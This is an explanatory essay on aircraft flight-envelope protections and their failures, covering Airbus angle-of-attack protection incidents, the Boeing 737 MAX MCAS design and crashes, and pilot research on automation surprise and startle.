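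Unlike at Perpignan, the trim was still automatic, so a sustained push on the stick would probably have brought the tailplane back. But the stall warning discouraged this. It was designed to stop when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because vane readings are unreliable at such speeds. The aircraft was sinking so steeply that its measured speed fell below 60 knots, and the warning stopped while it was still in a deep stall. When the pilot lowered the nose, the measured speed rose and the warning came back, as if his correct action had caused the stall.

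The blockage cleared and valid airspeeds returned within about a minute, but the protection stayed off because the computers remained in alternate law for the rest of the flight. Designers have reason to be cautious, since data that have just been wrong may be wrong again. A system that rejects doubtful data more quickly will cause fewer accidents like Qantas 72, but it will more often leave pilots unprotected, as on Air France 447.

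### Correct data and a hard landing at Bilbao

A protection can also do harm when its sensors are accurate. On 7 February 2001, an Iberia A320 with 143 people on board was about to land at Bilbao in strong, changing gusts. An upward gust increases the angle of attack even if the pilot does nothing. If the air rises at speed w and the aircraft flies at speed V, the increase is roughly arctan(w/V), so a 15-knot updraft adds about 6 degrees at 140 knots.

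The aircraft was sinking quickly, so the pilots tried to abandon the landing and both pulled their sticks fully back. But the angle-of-attack protection had activated and prevented the nose from rising. The aircraft hit the runway hard enough to collapse the nose gear. Everyone survived, but the aircraft never flew again.

Spanish investigators concluded that the designers had not considered this combination of gusts and simultaneous pilot inputs. Airbus later changed the software. The protection similarly weakened the captain's flare on the Hudson eight years later, but it had a much clearer effect on the outcome at Bilbao.

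The computers treated the rise in angle of attack as the start of a stall. Lowering the nose for two seconds would have done little harm at 5,000 feet, but a few feet above the runway it made a hard impact almost certain. Even a partly stalled wing might have cushioned the landing. In the threshold formula, F rises sharply near the ground while the harm from a brief stall falls. A fixed limit on angle of attack does not account for this.

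### The 2025 recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down. American investigators counted 22 people injured, according to FlightGlobal's *JetBlue A320 lost 100ft altitude in upset that preceded software grounding*. A month later, Airbus called for urgent changes to about 6,000 A320-family aircraft. Most only needed to be returned to an earlier software version.

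The published findings do not show that a protection function was involved. EASA's emergency order listed a malfunction of one of the computers that control the elevators and ailerons as a possible contributing factor. It also stated that the autopilot had stayed engaged. A false activation of the angle-of-attack protection is therefore unlikely, because on the A320 family the autopilot disconnects shortly after the angle of attack passes the level where that protection starts.

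Airbus warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt data needed by the flight controls. For Qantas 72, the ATSB had considered a similar mechanism, in which a high-energy particle from the atmosphere strikes a chip and changes its data. The ATSB had too little evidence to decide whether this had happened, but in 2011 it warned that such particles were a continuing hazard and that no certification requirements specifically guarded against them. Better angle-of-attack vanes would not help, because the error arises after the data have reached a computer.

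### Why three sensors can outvote the truth

Like the Trident's two-probe check, voting among three sensors works well only if they fail independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability q of a vane giving a badly wrong reading on any one flight is 1 in 10,000. If the vanes fail independently, the chance that at least two of the three fail on the same flight is about 3q², or three in 100 million.

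Now suppose moisture freezes two vanes at once on one flight in a million. The total chance of losing two vanes rises more than thirtyfold, and nearly all of it comes from ice. Making each vane ten times less likely to fail from other causes would hardly change the total. Adding identical vanes would help only if enough of them stayed free of ice to form a majority.

Ice is also likely to make the failed sensors agree, because vanes that freeze together in steady flight stop at nearly the same angle. As soon as the aircraft's speed changes, the working vane will appear to be the faulty one. Vanes that break for unrelated reasons usually give different readings, so a computer can detect that something is wrong.

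This also limits the value of the Airbus analysts' estimate of less than one double failure in a billion flight hours. They based it on the equipment makers' studies of how the A330's air data units could fail, and such studies may leave out causes like a worker hosing down the aircraft. Two A320-family aircraft each had a pair of vanes freeze at matching angles, within six years of each other, and the whole family had flown far fewer than a billion hours.

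Regulators responded partly by improving the angle-of-attack sensors. EASA's *AD 2015-0087* (2015), an order to airlines prompted by the Lufthansa incident, concerned replacing these sensors on the A320 family. A US Department of Transportation rule required airlines to replace certain sensors and to inspect others and test their heating. Such measures make the sensors less likely to fail together, but all three can still freeze for the same reason.

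A better check uses instruments that fail in different ways. Gyroscopes and accelerometers inside the aircraft measure the pitch θ (the angle of the nose above the horizon) and help to calculate the flight-path angle γ (the angle at which the aircraft is climbing). With the wings level and no vertical wind, the angle of attack is:

α ≈ θ − γ

If an aircraft flies level with its nose 15 degrees up, its angle of attack must be about 15 degrees, even if two vanes both read 4 degrees. The ATSB lists a comparison between pitch and angle of attack among the features that, in hindsight, could have prevented the Qantas dives or reduced their effect.

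Such an estimate cannot replace the vanes, because it misses vertical gusts like those at Bilbao, but it can still reveal a frozen vane. A gust usually makes the estimate and the vane reading disagree for a few seconds, whereas a frozen vane can make them disagree for an hour. The computers can therefore wait for a lasting disagreement before they reject the reading that most vanes share.

A similar method can replace a lost airspeed. Setting lift equal to weight in the lift equation and solving for speed gives:

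V = √(2W/(ρSC))

W is the aircraft's weight, and the computers can calculate the lift coefficient C from the angle of attack. On Air France 447, the vanes could have supplied that angle while the pitot probes were blocked. For an aircraft of about the A330's size weighing 200 tonnes at 35,000 feet, a lift coefficient of 0.5 gives a speed of about 239 metres per second, or 465 knots. Boeing's 787 calculates a backup airspeed from the angle of attack and inertial data, and Airbus has developed backup speed displays.

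Engineers can also use such an estimate to keep a protection working after the probes fail. The estimated speed may be too rough for precise flying, but it can be good enough to set a cautious limit on angle of attack. Such a limit might have stopped the pilot of Air France 447 from pulling the aircraft into a stall.

Each additional check can introduce new errors. The ATSB notes that designers must weigh extra safeguards against the complexity they add. Airbus added its 1.2-second rule to handle two faulty vanes, but 17 years later the rule let a single faulty unit put an otherwise sound aircraft into a dive.

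## MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX relied on one angle-of-attack vane at a time, whereas the Airbus computers compared several. In 2018 and 2019, false readings made MCAS push the nose down on two flights soon after take-off. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

### Why Boeing added MCAS

The 737 MAX is an updated 737 Next Generation (NG) with larger engines, which Boeing mounted higher and farther forward. At a large angle of attack, the new engines and their casings tend to push the nose up, so the pilot needs less force to keep pulling back on the control column.

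American rules require the pilot to have to pull the control column with at least a certain force as the aircraft nears a stall or turns very tightly. The FAA (2020) explains, in a review issued when it cleared the MAX to fly again, that the MAX's column would have felt lighter than the rules allow in some small parts of the flight envelope. Boeing made some aerodynamic changes and added MCAS to the flight control software. MCAS tilts the horizontal stabiliser (tailplane) to lower the nose, so the pilot has to pull harder to hold the same angle. Boeing also wanted the MAX to feel like the NG, so that airlines could move pilots between the two with little extra training.

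Boeing objected when the press called MCAS an anti-stall system, and the official documents mostly support Boeing. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) describes MCAS as part of the speed trim system, which improves the aircraft's handling in pitch. The FAA and Boeing found in tests that the MAX's basic stall behaviour met the rules with or without MCAS. MCAS sets no maximum angle of attack, so a pilot who keeps pulling back on the control column can still stall the aircraft.

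The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) records that Boeing revised MCAS in March 2016 partly to improve the aircraft's stall characteristics at low speed. MCAS was therefore an anti-stall system in the limited sense that it made the aircraft harder to pull into a stall. The Boeing 777's heavier column has a similar purpose. But MCAS did this by moving the whole stabiliser, which can overpower the elevators that the pilot controls with the column.

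### How the original version worked

MCAS could act only with the autopilot off and the flaps fully retracted. It started when one of the aircraft's two vanes measured an angle of attack above a threshold, which varied with the Mach number. It then moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second. The total movement was smaller at high speed, where the stabiliser is more effective, and could reach 2.5 degrees at low speed, which took about nine seconds. When the measured angle fell again, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.

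Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. But releasing the switches, even after a tap, reset MCAS, which would otherwise have made only one movement. If the vane still showed a large angle, MCAS began another nose-down movement five seconds later. With a vane stuck at a high reading, this cycle could continue indefinitely.

Each activation moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount from wherever it already was, so small shortfalls in the pilot's corrections added up. If m is the movement per activation and bᵢ is the pilot's correction after activation i, the stabiliser ends up out of position by:

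M = (m − b₁) + (m − b₂) + … + (m − bₙ)

Suppose, with invented figures, that MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees each time it activates and the pilot reverses 2 degrees of it. After five activations, the stabiliser is 2.5 degrees out of position, the same as after one uncorrected activation.

The 737 has cutout switches that stop the automatic trim when a pilot moves the column against it. MCAS had to bypass the switch that responds to pulling, because it was designed to make the column heavier while the pilot was pulling. As a result, pilots could not stop a false activation by pulling back on the column, which would have been a natural way to do it.

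Pilots could also disconnect the stabiliser's motor with two switches on the centre console. This stopped MCAS for as long as the switches stayed off, but it disabled the electric trim too. The crew then had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand, which takes more effort at higher speeds.

MCAS was therefore a soft limit in principle, because pilots could override it in two ways, but Boeing had not told them that it existed.

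### More authority, same hazard rating

Boeing first designed MCAS for manoeuvres with unusually high g-loads and large angles of attack at medium Mach numbers, so a faulty vane alone would have been unlikely to trigger it in ordinary flight. Boeing then extended MCAS to low speeds, where it had to work at normal g-loads, which removed this protection. MCAS also had to move the stabiliser farther at low speeds, and the final limit of 2.5 degrees was about four times the figure in the original safety analysis.

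Boeing had rated a false activation of MCAS in the normal flight envelope as a "major" hazard, meaning that it might reduce control or increase the crew's workload. "Hazardous" and "catastrophic" are the more serious ratings. The rating determines how strict the safety requirements for the equipment are. After extending MCAS in 2016, Boeing had pilots assess it again in a moving simulator and left the rating unchanged.

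In the simulator tests, Boeing's engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, and the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and watched the nose drop. The engineers did not simulate a faulty vane, which would also have set off the stick shaker and produced warnings about airspeed and altitude. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Indonesia's investigators found that Boeing had not examined repeated false activations either.

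The "major" rating depended on four assumptions about pilots, which the NTSB found consistent with FAA rules and guidance:

- They would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with normal use of the controls.
- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to remove the extra force on the column, for example by trimming.
- They would follow any emergency procedure they had memorised.

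Boeing also assumed, following FAA guidance, that pilots would respond within three seconds. In that time MCAS moves the stabiliser 0.8 degrees, about a third of its maximum movement, while a crew that takes ten seconds to respond has to counter the full movement.

The FAA didn't repeat its safety analysis when Boeing increased MCAS's authority. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of the FAA and nine foreign regulators, later thought that FAA specialists would probably have examined the design more closely if they had fully understood it. The panel believed they would then likely have found that the stabiliser could overpower the elevators.

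### The Lion Air crew that landed

Before the crashes, the crew of a Lion Air 737 MAX survived the same fault on 28 October 2018. The plane took off in Indonesia with a replacement vane on its left side that read about 20 degrees too high because the repair company had calibrated it wrongly. *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (Anchorage Daily News, 2019) reports that the company's procedures left out a check that should have caught the error.

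The captain's stick shaker started as the nose lifted for take-off and continued for the whole flight. The instruments on his side showed a lower speed and altitude than the true ones. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it up again, and the cycle repeated several times before they realised that the aircraft was trimming itself.

The captain then switched off the stabiliser motor. When he switched it on again, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched it back off and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

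After landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude warnings and a warning light for the system that controls the column's feel. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) includes the incomplete log entry among the factors that Indonesia's investigators listed. The next crew took over the aircraft with the same faulty vane and without a full account of what had happened on the previous flight.

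### Lion Air flight 610

The next day, the aircraft took off from Jakarta as flight 610. The NTSB's account, which it based on the preliminary investigation, gives this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Nose lifts for take-off | The captain's stick shaker starts; the speed and altitude on his side read low |
| Flaps fully retracted | First automatic nose-down movement, lasting 10 seconds; the crew trims nose-up |
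| 5 seconds after the crew stops trimming | Second movement; the crew trims nose-up again |
| Next phase, almost 2 minutes | The crew extends the flaps, which keeps MCAS from acting |
| Next 6 minutes, flaps retracted again | More than 20 automatic movements; the crew counters each one, but the last few only partly |
| About 13 minutes after take-off | The aircraft hits the sea, killing all 189 people on board |

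Twenty activations in six minutes is one every 18 seconds. Even a crew that usually corrected the trim well would have had trouble doing so every time. If, for illustration, each correction had a 95 per cent chance of being sufficient, the chance that all 20 would be is only 36 per cent.

By extending the flaps, the crew had stopped MCAS, but nothing told them so. They retracted the flaps and the problem came back.

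On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for a false angle-of-attack reading to the flight manual. Crews were to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which included switching off its motor, and leave the motor off for the rest of the flight. The FAA had concluded from the earlier Lion Air flight that an average crew with no prior knowledge could work out the problem and handle it. That flight was weak evidence, because two crews had faced the fault by then and the other had crashed.

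### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi on 10 March 2019, at 05:38 Coordinated Universal Time. The NTSB's preliminary account and the summary in SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* together give these events:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Shortly after lift-off | The left vane's reading jumps to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right; the captain's stick shaker starts |
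| After the flaps retract | Automatic nose-down movement lasting 9 seconds |
| 3 seconds after it ends | The captain trims nose-up, but only partly reverses it |
| 5 seconds after he stops | Second automatic movement, which he fully reverses |
| Shortly afterwards | The crew discusses the stabiliser motor switches and apparently turns the motor off |
| About 32 seconds before impact | Two brief nose-up trim inputs, which suggest that the motor is on again |
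| 5 seconds after these inputs | Another automatic nose-down movement; the aircraft begins to dive |
| About 6 minutes after take-off | The aircraft hits the ground, killing all 157 people on board |

This crew apparently followed the main step in the FAA's instructions by turning the motor off. But the captain had not fully reversed the first movement, so the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down and the pilots had to keep pulling back to stay level. With the motor off, they had no electric trim. Turning it on again restored their trim switches but also allowed MCAS to move the stabiliser.

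On 13 March the FAA grounded the MAX, after satellite and physical evidence suggested a link between the two crashes.

### What the NTSB found about the assumed reactions

The NTSB found that the crews on the three flights reacted differently from one another and that none reacted as Boeing had assumed. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots' responses.

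The alerts indicated different problems. The stick shaker warned of an approaching stall, while the conflicting instrument readings required the checklists for unreliable airspeed and altitude. The stabiliser problem had its own checklist. Boeing had assumed that crews would recognise a continuous movement, but MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine or ten seconds, stopped, and started again after the pilots had trimmed. The FAA later extended the checklist to cover any uncommanded movement wrong for the flight conditions, whether or not it was continuous.

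The NTSB cited research showing that competing alerts can exceed people's mental capacity and narrow their attention, which delays the right response or leads them to deal with less urgent problems first. It also compared the two crashes with Air France 447, whose crew received a series of failure messages that did not help them identify the blocked airspeed probes.

The NTSB asked the FAA to make Boeing reassess the MAX, taking into account every alert that a fault could set off, and to require the same for other airliners wherever a manufacturer had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly. It also wanted the FAA to develop a way to test such assumptions, and it wanted cockpit systems that tell pilots which action to take first.

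### The dispute over flight 302

Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau published its final report on Ethiopian flight 302 on 23 December 2022. The report's single probable cause was repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS because of a false angle of attack, together with an "unrecoverable activation system", as quoted in Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*. The investigators argued that the crew had neither a suitable procedure nor the training to recover. Amdeye Ayalew, who headed the investigation, also blamed Boeing for failing to disclose problems with MCAS early, according to Africanews' *Ethiopia state investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737* (2022).

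American and French investigators had taken part in the inquiry, and both accepted that MCAS had pushed the nose down. But the NTSB thought the crew's handling of the emergency should also count as a cause. It published its comments itself because Ethiopia had left them out of the final report (NTSB, 2022).

The NTSB also disputed Ethiopia's explanation of the sensor failure. It found that an object, most likely a bird, had broken off the sensor's vane, and complained that Ethiopia had omitted the evidence for this. It said the finding that crews lacked information about MCAS was misleading, because Boeing had sent that information to every MAX operator four months before the crash.

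France's investigation bureau, the BEA, responded in its *Safety investigation into the accident to the Boeing 737 registered ET-AVJ* (2023) and in separate comments on the Ethiopian report. It objected mainly to how the report treated the period before MCAS first acted. Flightradar24's *Ethiopian 302 final report* quotes the BEA's view that the crew's actions and teamwork were already inadequate by then.

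Both sides had interests to protect. Ethiopia's government owns the airline, and the NTSB represents the country where Boeing designed and built the aircraft. But the NTSB had criticised Boeing's assumptions in 2019, so it was not simply defending the company.

The first Lion Air crew recovered from repeated false activations of MCAS, so "unrecoverable" is too strong a description of the system in general. But the Ethiopian crew crashed even though they evidently knew about the motor switches. A bulletin sent to an airline also prepares pilots much less than practice in a simulator with the stick shaker running.

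The case against the design is much the same whether a bird or an electrical fault disabled the vane, because one bad vane was enough to trigger MCAS. The crew's mistakes matter more, but they do not excuse the design. When Boeing rated the hazard of a false activation as "major", it assumed that pilots would keep the resulting harm, F, small, but two of the three crews known to have faced a false activation crashed.

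### What the redesign changed

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again on 18 November 2020. Its review pairs most of the original defects with a change:

| Defect | Change |
|---|---|
| One faulty vane could trigger MCAS | The computers compare both vanes. If the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight |
| The pilot's trimming reset MCAS, so it acted repeatedly | MCAS acts once each time the angle becomes too large, and resets only after the angle has fallen well below the threshold |
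| Repeated movements could overpower the elevators | MCAS stops while the pilot can still control the aircraft with the column alone |
| A warning that the vanes disagreed worked only on aircraft with an optional gauge | The warning works on every MAX |
| Pilots did not know about MCAS or how to respond to its failure | Pilots receive training on MCAS, and Boeing added or revised eight emergency procedures |
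| A wrongly calibrated vane could pass through repair | Repairers make an independent final check |
| A rare computer fault could also move the stabiliser | Each flight control computer checks the other's trim commands and can shut them off |

The Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* (2020) notes that the required training includes simulator sessions on MCAS failures.

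MCAS now activates only if the measured angle of attack rises past the threshold after the flaps are up. This change might have prevented both crashes. On both flights the left vane was already reading far too high before the flaps were up, so the new version would probably never have activated.

With only two vanes, the computers can detect a disagreement but cannot determine which vane is wrong, so they switch MCAS off. The pilot then loses only some heaviness in the column in conditions that airliners rarely meet, whereas a similar shutdown on an Airbus would remove an important protection. The comparison would not detect the error if both vanes were wrong by similar amounts. If the electronics detect an electrical fault in one vane, MCAS continues using the other alone. The FAA accepts this because a second failure on the same flight is extremely unlikely, and because MCAS could then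 make only one movement of at most 2.5 degrees.

Pulling the column still does not switch MCAS off. What has changed is that a pilot who pulls can now outweigh it.

A US law of December 2022 requires airlines to equip existing MAX aircraft with a "synthetic" angle of attack, which, like the estimate described earlier, is calculated from other instruments. If the two vanes disagree, it could show which one is wrong. The deadline is three years after the FAA certifies the MAX 10, the largest version.

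### Does MCAS discredit overrides in general?

Critics of automation can point out that Boeing's engineers and the FAA both examined and approved this override. If they could be so wrong about how a fault would look to pilots, their judgement of other systems is also open to doubt. The objection is serious because Boeing told the NTSB that it used the same assumptions about pilots for the flight controls of all its models.

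But other designers had avoided most of these defects. In the 1960s, the Trident's stick pusher required matching readings from two probes. Boeing's KC-46 military tanker has a function also called MCAS, which disengages when the pilot moves the controls.

MCAS also offered unusually little benefit for its risks. The MAX's stall behaviour was acceptable without it, so H, the harm from leaving the pilot alone, was small, while F, the harm from a wrongful override, included the loss of the aircraft. If F is 1,000 times H, an invented ratio, an override is justified only when the chance that the pilot is wrong exceeds 99.9 per cent. A single unchecked vane could not provide that confidence. The redesign makes false triggers much less harmful, which lowers the threshold, and rarer, which makes it easier to reach.

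The crashes are therefore evidence against any override that is safe only if a surprised crew identifies a fault and cancels the override within seconds. They are only weak evidence against systems that prevent real stalls using well-checked data. The redesigned MCAS no longer depends on such a quick response from the crew, but its benefit is still small. In November 2019 Jim Marko, a manager at Canada's aviation regulator, suggested that his foreign counterparts consider removing MCAS. The FAA kept it because the MAX would not meet the rules on column force without it or something comparable.

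## Automation surprise in experiments and surveys

Boeing assumed that a pilot would recognise an MCAS activation and respond within three seconds. When Boeing made that assumption, psychologists had spent more than two decades studying how pilots react when an aircraft does something unexpected.

### Hidden modes and weak feedback

In the 1980s airliners gained flight management systems, computers that store the planned route and direct the autopilot and engine thrust. Pilots began to ask each other what the system was doing and how it had got into that state. Nadine Sarter and David Woods of Ohio State University investigated these complaints for NASA. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) brought together a survey of pilots, a simulator experiment and a paper on mode errors.

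In the experiment, airline pilots flew a simulated trip containing events that tested how well they understood the system and could follow its behaviour. They could operate it on an ordinary flight, but in less common situations many could not say how a mode worked, missed a change of mode, or wrongly predicted what the system would do next.

A mode determines what a control or number means. On early Airbus A320s, one knob set the descent as either an angle or a vertical speed, and the display showed "-3.3" for 3.3 degrees and "-33" for 3,300 feet per minute. On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 descended towards Strasbourg at about 3,300 feet per minute and hit a mountain, killing 87 people. The crew may have meant to select 3.3 degrees, which at 145 knots is about 850 feet per minute. Airbus later changed the display to make the two harder to confuse.

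Modes can also change without anyone touching a control. When an aircraft reaches its selected altitude, the autopilot switches from climbing to holding that altitude. Often the only sign is a few new letters at the top of a screen, which a busy pilot can easily miss.

Sarter and Woods wrote a 1997 handbook chapter, "Automation Surprises", with Charles Billings, the NASA researcher who argued for keeping pilots in command. The chapter treats these events as breakdowns in coordination between pilot and machine, for which neither is solely to blame. Most involved the autopilot or the flight management system, and few were overrides. But envelope protection can create the same conditions, as it did on the A340 over the North Atlantic in 2000, when the crew received no message that it had engaged.

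### How often pilots are surprised

Laboratory studies cannot measure how often automation surprises happen on real flights. De Boer and Hurts, in *Automation surprise*, estimated from a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots that each pilot has about three a year. The typical respondent made 28 flights a month, so this is roughly one surprise in every 110 flights.

Few of the surprises had serious consequences. In 90 per cent of cases the aircraft did not enter an undesired state, and only one pilot reported damage. One pilot said that programming a new approach while already flying one could make the aircraft turn back towards the start. The pilot understood why, but was still briefly surprised.

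In *Models of Automation Surprise*, De Boer and Dekker used the same answers to compare two explanations. The first is that pilots trust the automation too much and stop checking it, in which case a single surprise should sharply reduce their trust. The second is that pilots misunderstand what the system is doing and notice their mistake when events no longer match what they expect.

The answers fitted the second account better. Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 59 per cent said their trust in the automation had not changed, and 9 per cent reported a large drop. Only 38 (21 per cent) named excessive trust or complacency as a cause.

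The most common explanation, named by 63 per cent of these pilots, was a system malfunction. De Boer and Dekker argued that most of these reported malfunctions were misunderstandings, because aircraft systems rarely fail. That is plausible, but they had no flight data to check it, and a pilot who misunderstands a system may give the same answer as one who has found a real fault.

A more basic limit of self-report is that pilots cannot report a surprise they never noticed. In the survey, 89 per cent said they discovered the problem themselves and only 5 per cent credited the other pilot. If the two pilots in a crew were equally likely to notice first, these percentages should be much closer. Perhaps an event that a colleague catches early does not feel like a surprise, or pilots remember their own successes better. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that memory, self-esteem and voluntary participation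 may have affected the answers.

The survey is therefore good evidence that most surprises are harmless, but weak evidence about the rare harmful ones and about whether pilots would keep trusting a machine that had pushed the nose down near the ground.

### The same emergency with and without warning

Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams used a realistic simulator to test how 18 active Boeing 747 pilots responded to emergencies, including a stall, wind shear and an engine failure. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, all 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched those they had practised in training. When the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

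The pilots evidently knew the procedures, so their difficulty was recognising when to use them. Airline training can hide this problem, because a pilot who knows that the next exercise is a stall does not have to diagnose one.

In an experiment reported in *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training*, airline pilots were briefed on stall recovery and then faced a surprise stall. Fewer than a quarter strictly followed the procedure, and fewer than half kept pushing the nose down until the stall warning stopped. But the experiment did not include a comparable stall that the pilots expected, so it cannot separate the effect of surprise from that of a lack of skill.

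Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) added that comparison in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*. Twenty airline pilots practised recoveries, and then each faced the same stall twice, once expecting it and once by surprise. Half faced the surprise stall first. The simulator produced a tailwind that cut airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds, and it trimmed the nose up.

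To make the stall a surprise, the researchers told the pilots they had moved on to a study of sensory illusions. Just before the stall, they asked each pilot to rate his motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles, which drew his eyes away from the instruments. The pilots rated their surprise at 8.4 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 1.4 when they expected the stall.

The researchers scored four parts of the recovery:

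| Part of the recovery | Pilots who managed it when expecting the stall | Pilots who managed it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the automatic throttle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lower the nose before making strong roll or rudder inputs | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lower the nose enough to stop the stick shaker and keep it from returning | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the trim to help lower the nose | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

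No pilot did better when surprised, and 14 did worse. The biggest decline was in lowering the nose first, the step a stick pusher performs. A pilot could fail this test by pulling back, as the captain of Colgan Air flight 3407 did, or by lowering the nose and rolling hard at the same moment.

When the stall surprised them, the pilots took 4.1 seconds to respond, compared with 2.0 seconds when they expected it, though some of the difference came from looking away. They also lost about 12 per cent more height, but all of them recovered safely.

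Many pilots also made mistakes when they knew the stall was coming, so the short practice session had not made them proficient. Landman and colleagues accept that fuller training might have protected them from the effects of surprise. None of the pilots noticed that the simulator had changed the trim. Its silent trim wheels may have made the change harder to notice, but the result fits the accidents at Perpignan and over the Atlantic, where the pilots did not correct automatic trim that worked against a recovery.

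The same surprise can lead pilots to make different mistakes. PsyPost describes an eye-tracking experiment in which every pilot lowered the nose during an expected stall and none reduced power. In an unexpected stall, some pilots reduced power, and they spent longer looking at the flight instruments. Others did not lower the nose, and they spent less time looking at the altimeter and vertical speed indicator. The pilots who reduced power may have misdiagnosed the problem, so a clearer explanation would help them most. Those who did not lower the nose may not have realised there was a problem, so they would benefit most from a stronger alert.

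### What startle adds to surprise

The stall in Landman's experiment startled the pilots as well as surprising them. Their average startle rating rose from 1.2 to 4.3 out of 10, so the experiment cannot show whether startle or surprise impaired their performance more.

*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) reports that the startle reflex begins in the face about 14 milliseconds after the stimulus. Startle can impair simple movements for 3 seconds, complex movements for up to 10 seconds, and information processing for 30 to 60 seconds. Surprise may last longer than startle, depending on how much a person has to rethink. Colgan flight 3407 hit the ground 27 seconds after the stick shaker started, so startle could have affected the captain's thinking until impact.

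In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate startle from surprise. Each of 26 professional pilots flew eight short flights alone in a moving simulator of a light twin-engined aircraft. Two of the flights were normal. Events in the others included an engine failure, a lightning strike, a blank display and a false stall warning. Around each event, the pilots heard a series of numbers and had to press a button once for odd and twice for even. Slower presses suggested that they had less attention to spare.

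Each extra point on a five-point startle scale went with a 49-millisecond delay in responding, after allowing for differences between pilots and flights. Surprise had no significant separate effect. Going from the lowest startle rating to the highest would therefore add about a fifth of a second to each response. An engine failure added about a quarter of a second beyond any effect of startle, because the pilot also had to keep the aircraft under control.

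This is consistent with Landman's earlier result, because a pilot can sort odd numbers from even ones without understanding why the aircraft is behaving strangely, but has to understand the situation to choose the right recovery. Chen and colleagues suggest that the surprising events in their study may have been too simple to require much rethinking. The pilots were probably also less startled than they would be in a real emergency, since they knew they were safe.

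The false stall warning is the most relevant to anti-stall systems. In the simulation, a bird struck the angle-of-attack sensor and set off a continuous alarm and stick shaker, much as happened on Ethiopian flight 302. The aircraft flew normally and the pilots did not need to do anything, yet their responses remained slow throughout the 28 seconds of measurement, as they did when the aircraft had a real control problem. The effects of the lightning and the blank display faded quickly. The researchers think the persistent noise may explain the difference, which would mean that an alarm can keep taking up pilots' attention after it has alerted them.

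### Two conclusions that pull in opposite directions

Startled pilots make more mistakes, which is a reason to let a machine override them, but an unexplained override can itself startle a pilot. People on each side of the argument can cite the same experiments, but the two effects appear in different parts of the threshold formula.

A pilot startled by an emergency is less likely to recover unaided, which increases H, the harm from leaving a mistake alone. If the override itself startles the pilot, F increases because the pilot is less likely to recognise and cancel a false activation.

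In the following invented example, a mistake that nobody corrects does nine times as much harm as a false activation that nobody cancels. A calm pilot recovers unaided from half of all mistakes and cancels nine in ten false activations. Setting the harm of an uncancelled false activation at 1 gives these thresholds:

| Invented case | F | H | Override if the chance that the pilot is wrong exceeds |
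|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing startles the pilot | 0.1 | 4.5 | 2% |
| The emergency startles the pilot, who recovers unaided only one time in ten | 0.1 | 8.1 | 1% |
| The override startles the pilot, who cancels only half of false activations | 0.5 | 4.5 | 10% |
| Both | 0.5 | 8.1 | 6% |

In this example, startle from the override raises the threshold more than startle from the emergency lowers it. This is because cancellation had made F very small, so the design depended heavily on the pilot's ability to cancel. Startling the pilot would change F much less with a hard limit that the pilot cannot cancel.

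A startling override can also help less when it is correct, because the pilot may fight it, as pilots often do the first time they experience a stick pusher. The last row of the table omits this effect, so it rates overrides that pilots can overpower too favorably.

The two conclusions are not equally well supported. Casner, Landman and Chen all studied how pilots respond to unexpected events, but none had a machine take control from the pilot. The best evidence that overrides confuse pilots comes from accidents such as Staines and the MCAS crashes, and Chen's results with a false warning support it. An experiment that gave pilots the same override with and without an explanation would be more informative than another experiment with a surprise stall.

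### The skills that automation leaves unpractised

Automation surprises operators partly because they lack practice. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they could not work out how to automate. The operator has to watch a machine that almost never fails, which people do badly, and take over when it fails.

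By then the operator may have lost the skill. People keep a manual skill by using it, and they learn how a system behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. An operator with years of experience monitoring a system may still be a beginner at controlling it. The cases that need a human are also likely to be unusually hard, since the machine handles the easy ones. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs help, may require the most spending on training.

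Her argument applies more strongly to an autopilot than to an anti-stall system. A stick pusher that operates once in a pilot's career takes away almost no practice. Pilots who fly with envelope protection lose more, because they don't need to learn to sense an approaching stall. They may still suddenly have to fly without that protection, as happened on Air France 447.

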